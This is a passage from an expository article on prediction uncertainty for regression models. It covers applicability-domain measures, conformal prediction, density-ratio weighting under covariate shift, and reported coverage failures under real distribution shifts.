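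The localised intervals are infinite from about 44 to 56 degrees, where the window contains fewer than nine samples. If the engineer widened the window to 20 degrees each way, the interval at 50 degrees would use 50 samples, 25 from each side. Its half-width would be finite, at about 38 hours, but it would be based on errors at least 10 degrees away. Before using any finite interval, the engineer should therefore check how many calibration samples are near the new input, and how near.

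### The applicability domain

Chemists call the range of inputs in which they expect a model's predictions to be reliable the model's applicability domain. The idea is common in work on QSAR models, which predict a molecule's properties from its structure. There are many ways to define the domain, and an input can be inside it under one definition and outside it under another. The table applies several definitions to the example, assuming that the training data have the same gap as the calibration data.

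| Definition | An input is outside the domain if | Result at 50 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the centre | it is far from the average training input | inside, because 50 is the average |
| Distance to neighbours | its nearest training samples are far away | outside, if the cutoff is below 10 degrees |
| Density | training inputs are rare around it | outside, unless the density estimate assumes a single bell curve |
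| Ensemble disagreement | refitted versions of the model predict different values | depends on the model, and straight-line fits agree most closely here |
| Conformal half-width | the half-width exceeds the tolerance | depends on the score, as in the previous table |

The distance from the centre is usually a Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how much each input variable varies and how the variables vary together. Grasselli, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling*, show that many formulas for a model's own uncertainty have this form too. For linear regression, Gaussian processes and some approximations for neural networks, the formula is

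σ̂² = c² fᵀGf,

where f lists the features of the input, G is the inverse covariance matrix of the training features, and c is a constant that the user has to calibrate. The true values in the training set have little influence on G, so, as noted earlier for Gaussian processes, such a σ̂ can miss a familiar region where the model predicts badly.

σ̂ can also be small inside a gap in the data. If the only feature is temperature minus its average of 50, σ̂ is proportional to |x − 50|, so a studentised interval without a stabilising constant would have zero width at x = 50, the middle of the gap. Gaussian processes and neural networks use richer features that can respond to a gap, but calibration sets only the constant c, using samples from outside the gap.

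Domain measures need no calibration labels, so they can flag an unusual input immediately, but they don't attach a probability to the warning. Cortés-Ciriano and Bender (2019) point out in *Concepts and Applications of Conformal Prediction in Computational Drug Discovery* that a measure can rise with the error without guaranteeing that intervals contain a stated share of true values.

### A benchmark of eight domain measures

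Khurshid, Loganathan and Duvinage (2024) compared eight methods in *Comparative Evaluation of Applicability Domain Definition Methods for Regression Models*. Their motivation was vaccine production, where a model predicts a batch's yield and raw materials or equipment may change. They used seven regression models and five public datasets, taking 70% of each dataset for training and 30% for testing.

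For each method, the test samples were sorted from most to least trusted. The table shows what share could be accepted, in that order, before the average error of the accepted samples passed a limit based on the 25th percentile of the errors. The shares are averaged over the regression models. One method has four variants, and the table shows the one called kappa.

| Measure | Average share accepted | Range over the five datasets |
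|---|---|---|
| Disagreement in an ensemble of the same model | 62% | 48–75% |
| Leverage, a distance from the centre | 48% | 27–68% |
| Distance to the fifth-nearest training sample | 46% | 30–72% |
| Spread of a Bayesian neural network's predictions | 45% | 26–66% |
| Gaussian process variance | 36% | 9–70% |
| Disagreement in a random forest | 30% | 0–47% |
| Angle to the nearest training samples | 23% | 5–62% |
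| Correlation with the ensemble's training predictions | 5% | 1–10% |

Ensemble disagreement ranked first on average and on three of the five datasets. One advantage is that it comes from refitted versions of the model under test, while the Gaussian process, random forest and Bayesian network are separate models whose uncertainty concerns their own predictions. When Khurshid and colleagues also used the Bayesian network to make the predictions, the network's share rose from 45% to 68%. But this changed the model under test as well, and they note that more accurate models tend to get higher shares.

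They also ranked the methods by the area between a smoothed error curve and the average error. This area counts deviations both above and below the average, so a measure that ranked the inputs in reverse order would score just as well.

The benchmark had no deliberate gap or shift in the test inputs, so it shows how well the measures rank fairly familiar inputs, but not how they behave far from the data. It also didn't include conformal prediction. It supports a simple check for anyone who can retrain the model, which is to refit it on random resamples of the training data and confirm on labelled test samples that errors grow with the disagreement between the refitted models.

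### Conformal prediction as an alternative

Eklund, Norinder and colleagues argued for conformal prediction in *Application of Conformal Prediction in QSAR* (2012). They said domain measures are hard to interpret because it is unclear what it means for a molecule to be a certain distance outside the domain. A chemist would rather have an interval with a stated confidence. Conformal prediction can provide one and still use the domain measure in its score.

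Their better-performing score divides the absolute residual by

0.5 + 0.5λ + 0.5ξ.

λ is the molecule's distance to its nearest training molecules, and ξ is the spread of those neighbours' true values, both relative to the median. A typical molecule has a divisor of 1.5. Tripling its distance from its neighbours would raise the divisor to 2.5 and make the interval 67% wider.

A different formula can extrapolate very differently. The other score, which used exponentials of λ and ξ, gave solubility intervals an average width of about 10¹⁶ when it used three neighbours, although the solubility values spanned about 10 units. The additive formula with ten neighbours gave an average width of 2.4.

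Eklund and colleagues tested on the most recent molecules in each of five datasets, because chemists' new designs often differ from their old ones. With the additive score and ten neighbours, intervals meant to contain 95% of the true values missed 2% to 7% of them on three datasets, but 17% and 14% on the two largest. Those two had 499 calibration molecules each, so chance cannot explain the extra misses. A statistical test confirmed that the calibration and test scores had different distributions.

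Including distance in the score therefore didn't make the intervals reliable for new kinds of molecule. An engineer can repeat the test by comparing the scores of the newest labelled samples with the older calibration scores. The test matters most when the goal is to find something better than the samples already in the data. Cortés-Ciriano and Bender report that exchangeability failed when they applied conformal predictors trained on inactive molecules to active ones, which drug designers are looking for.

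### Reweighting when the mix of inputs changes

Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of the inputs while the distribution of the true value at each input stays the same. In a deterministic simulation, the true value at each input doesn't change if x includes every setting that affects the result. In a factory, its distribution may change, for example if a new raw material changes the yield and x doesn't include the material.

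*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) restores the average guarantee with a density ratio w(x). The ratio is how common x is among future inputs divided by how common it is among calibration inputs.

Weighted conformal prediction gives each calibration sample and the new input a weight equal to its density ratio. It then computes the threshold as in localised conformal prediction, but with these weights instead of kernel weights.

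Weighting works because the weights, divided by their total, are the probabilities that each of the n+1 samples is the new one when their order is unknown. These probabilities are equal if there is no shift, but under a shift, a sample whose input is eight times as common in future use as in calibration is eight times as likely to be the new one as a sample whose input is equally common in both. The new score is therefore at or below the threshold with probability at least 1−α.

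In the earlier example, the errors have standard deviations of 1 in region A and 3 in region B. If 80% of future inputs come from B and the calibration set has 50 samples from each region, the weights are 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 in A and 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 in B. With many calibration samples split equally between the regions, weighting raises the half-width from 3.85 to 4.60 and brings average coverage from 84% back to 90%. Coverage in B is still only 87.5%, because weighting corrects only the average across regions.

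By the earlier formula, the effective sample size is

(50 × 1.6 + 50 × 0.4)² / (50 × 1.6² + 50 × 0.4²) = 10,000 / 136 ≈ 74.

The loss is much greater if the calibration set has only ten samples from B.

| Calibration samples from A and B | Weight in A | Weight in B | Effective sample size | Approximate standard deviation of realised coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 74 | 3.5 points |
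| 90 and 10 | 0.22 | 8 | 16 | 7 points |

In the second row, a new input from B has 8/108, or 7.4%, of the total weight. At a 90% target, its interval is finite, but the half-width is at least the largest of the ten errors from B. At a 95% target, the interval is infinite.

Weighting cannot correct for regions where future inputs occur but calibration inputs never do, because the density ratio there is infinite. The theorem therefore requires every kind of future input to be possible in calibration. *KMM-CP* (2026), a method for covariate shift, makes the same assumption, as does *Conformal prediction with localization* (2019), which combines these weights with localised thresholds.

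Tibshirani and colleagues tested the weighting on 1,503 measurements of airfoil noise, using a quarter for calibration and a 90% coverage target. They created a shift by resampling the test data to favour certain inputs. Averaged over 5,000 random splits, ordinary split conformal prediction covered 90.2% of test points without the shift and 82.2% with it. Weighting with the true ratio raised coverage under the shift to 90.8%. Weighted coverage varied more between splits than ordinary coverage did without the shift, by about as much as expected from the smaller effective sample size.

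In practice the user has to estimate the ratio, which requires unlabelled future inputs. Tibshirani and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish these from calibration inputs. If the classifier gives an input a probability p of being a future one, the input's weight is p/(1−p). Average coverage was 91.0% with both logistic regression and random forests, but the test was favourable because it used only five input variables and an artificial shift of exactly the form that logistic regression assumes.

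The classifier can also help check for shift. If it cannot separate the two sets on held-out inputs, there is no sign of a large shift. A probability near 1 for an input suggests a gap in the calibration data there. The random forest sometimes gave a probability of exactly 1, so Tibshirani and colleagues capped it at 0.99 to avoid infinite weights. The cap can make an interval finite when it should be infinite, so the user should list the capped inputs separately.

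### Failures on real shifts

In *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?*, Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2023) tested ten methods on images. They calibrated every method to 90% coverage on images similar to the training data. Coverage stayed close to 90% on test images of the same kind. None of the five methods that predict for every image reached 90% on any of the six real-world datasets with a shift. Their coverage was 82% to 89% on the two mildest shifts, and 60% to 80% when predicting heart volume.

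The other five methods make no prediction for some images. One rejected images whose internal network features were rare in the training data. In a synthetic cell-counting task, the training images had 50 to 150 cells and the test images had 1 to 200. Rejecting nearly half of the test images raised coverage from 54% to 89%. In a heart-volume task, rejecting 29% raised coverage only from 73% to 75%.

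The heart study trained and calibrated its model on images of contracted hearts and tested it on images taken just before contraction, when the volume is larger. Choosing samples by their true value can change the distribution of true values at a given input, so density-ratio weights might not have fixed this failure either.

These results support testing on labelled samples from the new source, even when the inputs look familiar. Thirty samples can reveal a large drop in coverage. The chance that seven or more of the 30 prediction intervals miss the true value is under 3% if coverage is 90%, but 84% if coverage is 70%.

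A workflow can also produce inputs unlike the calibration data. In *Multivariate conformal uncertainty propagation in multitask atomistic simulation*, Fisher, Herbst and colleagues (2026) studied a surrogate for the energies and forces in silicon crystals. With 120 calibration crystals and 80 test crystals, all drawn at random, coverage matched the target. They then used the surrogate to calculate elastic constants, which describe how a crystal resists deformation. One method deforms a single crystal in 24 ways, then uses the surrogate to adjust the atoms' positions and predict the 24 energies.

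Calibrating on crystals deformed in the same way would have required many more reference calculations, so the calibration set consisted of random groups of 24 crystals from the original data. The deformed versions of one crystal resemble each other more than 24 random crystals do, so the calibration and test groups are not exchangeable. In synthetic tests, this kind of mismatch made coverage too high. Approximations later in the workflow probably lowered coverage. Coverage mostly met its targets in the main examples but fell short in some variants, such as one with a larger crystal.

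Fisher and colleagues conclude that calibrating the energies doesn't capture the full effect of the deformation, the adjustment and the later approximations. To check the final intervals, a researcher can run the whole workflow with the reference method for a few randomly chosen crystals and count how often the interval contains the reference result. An engineer who uses a surrogate to search for better designs can similarly check its intervals by simulating a random sample of the designs that the search proposes.
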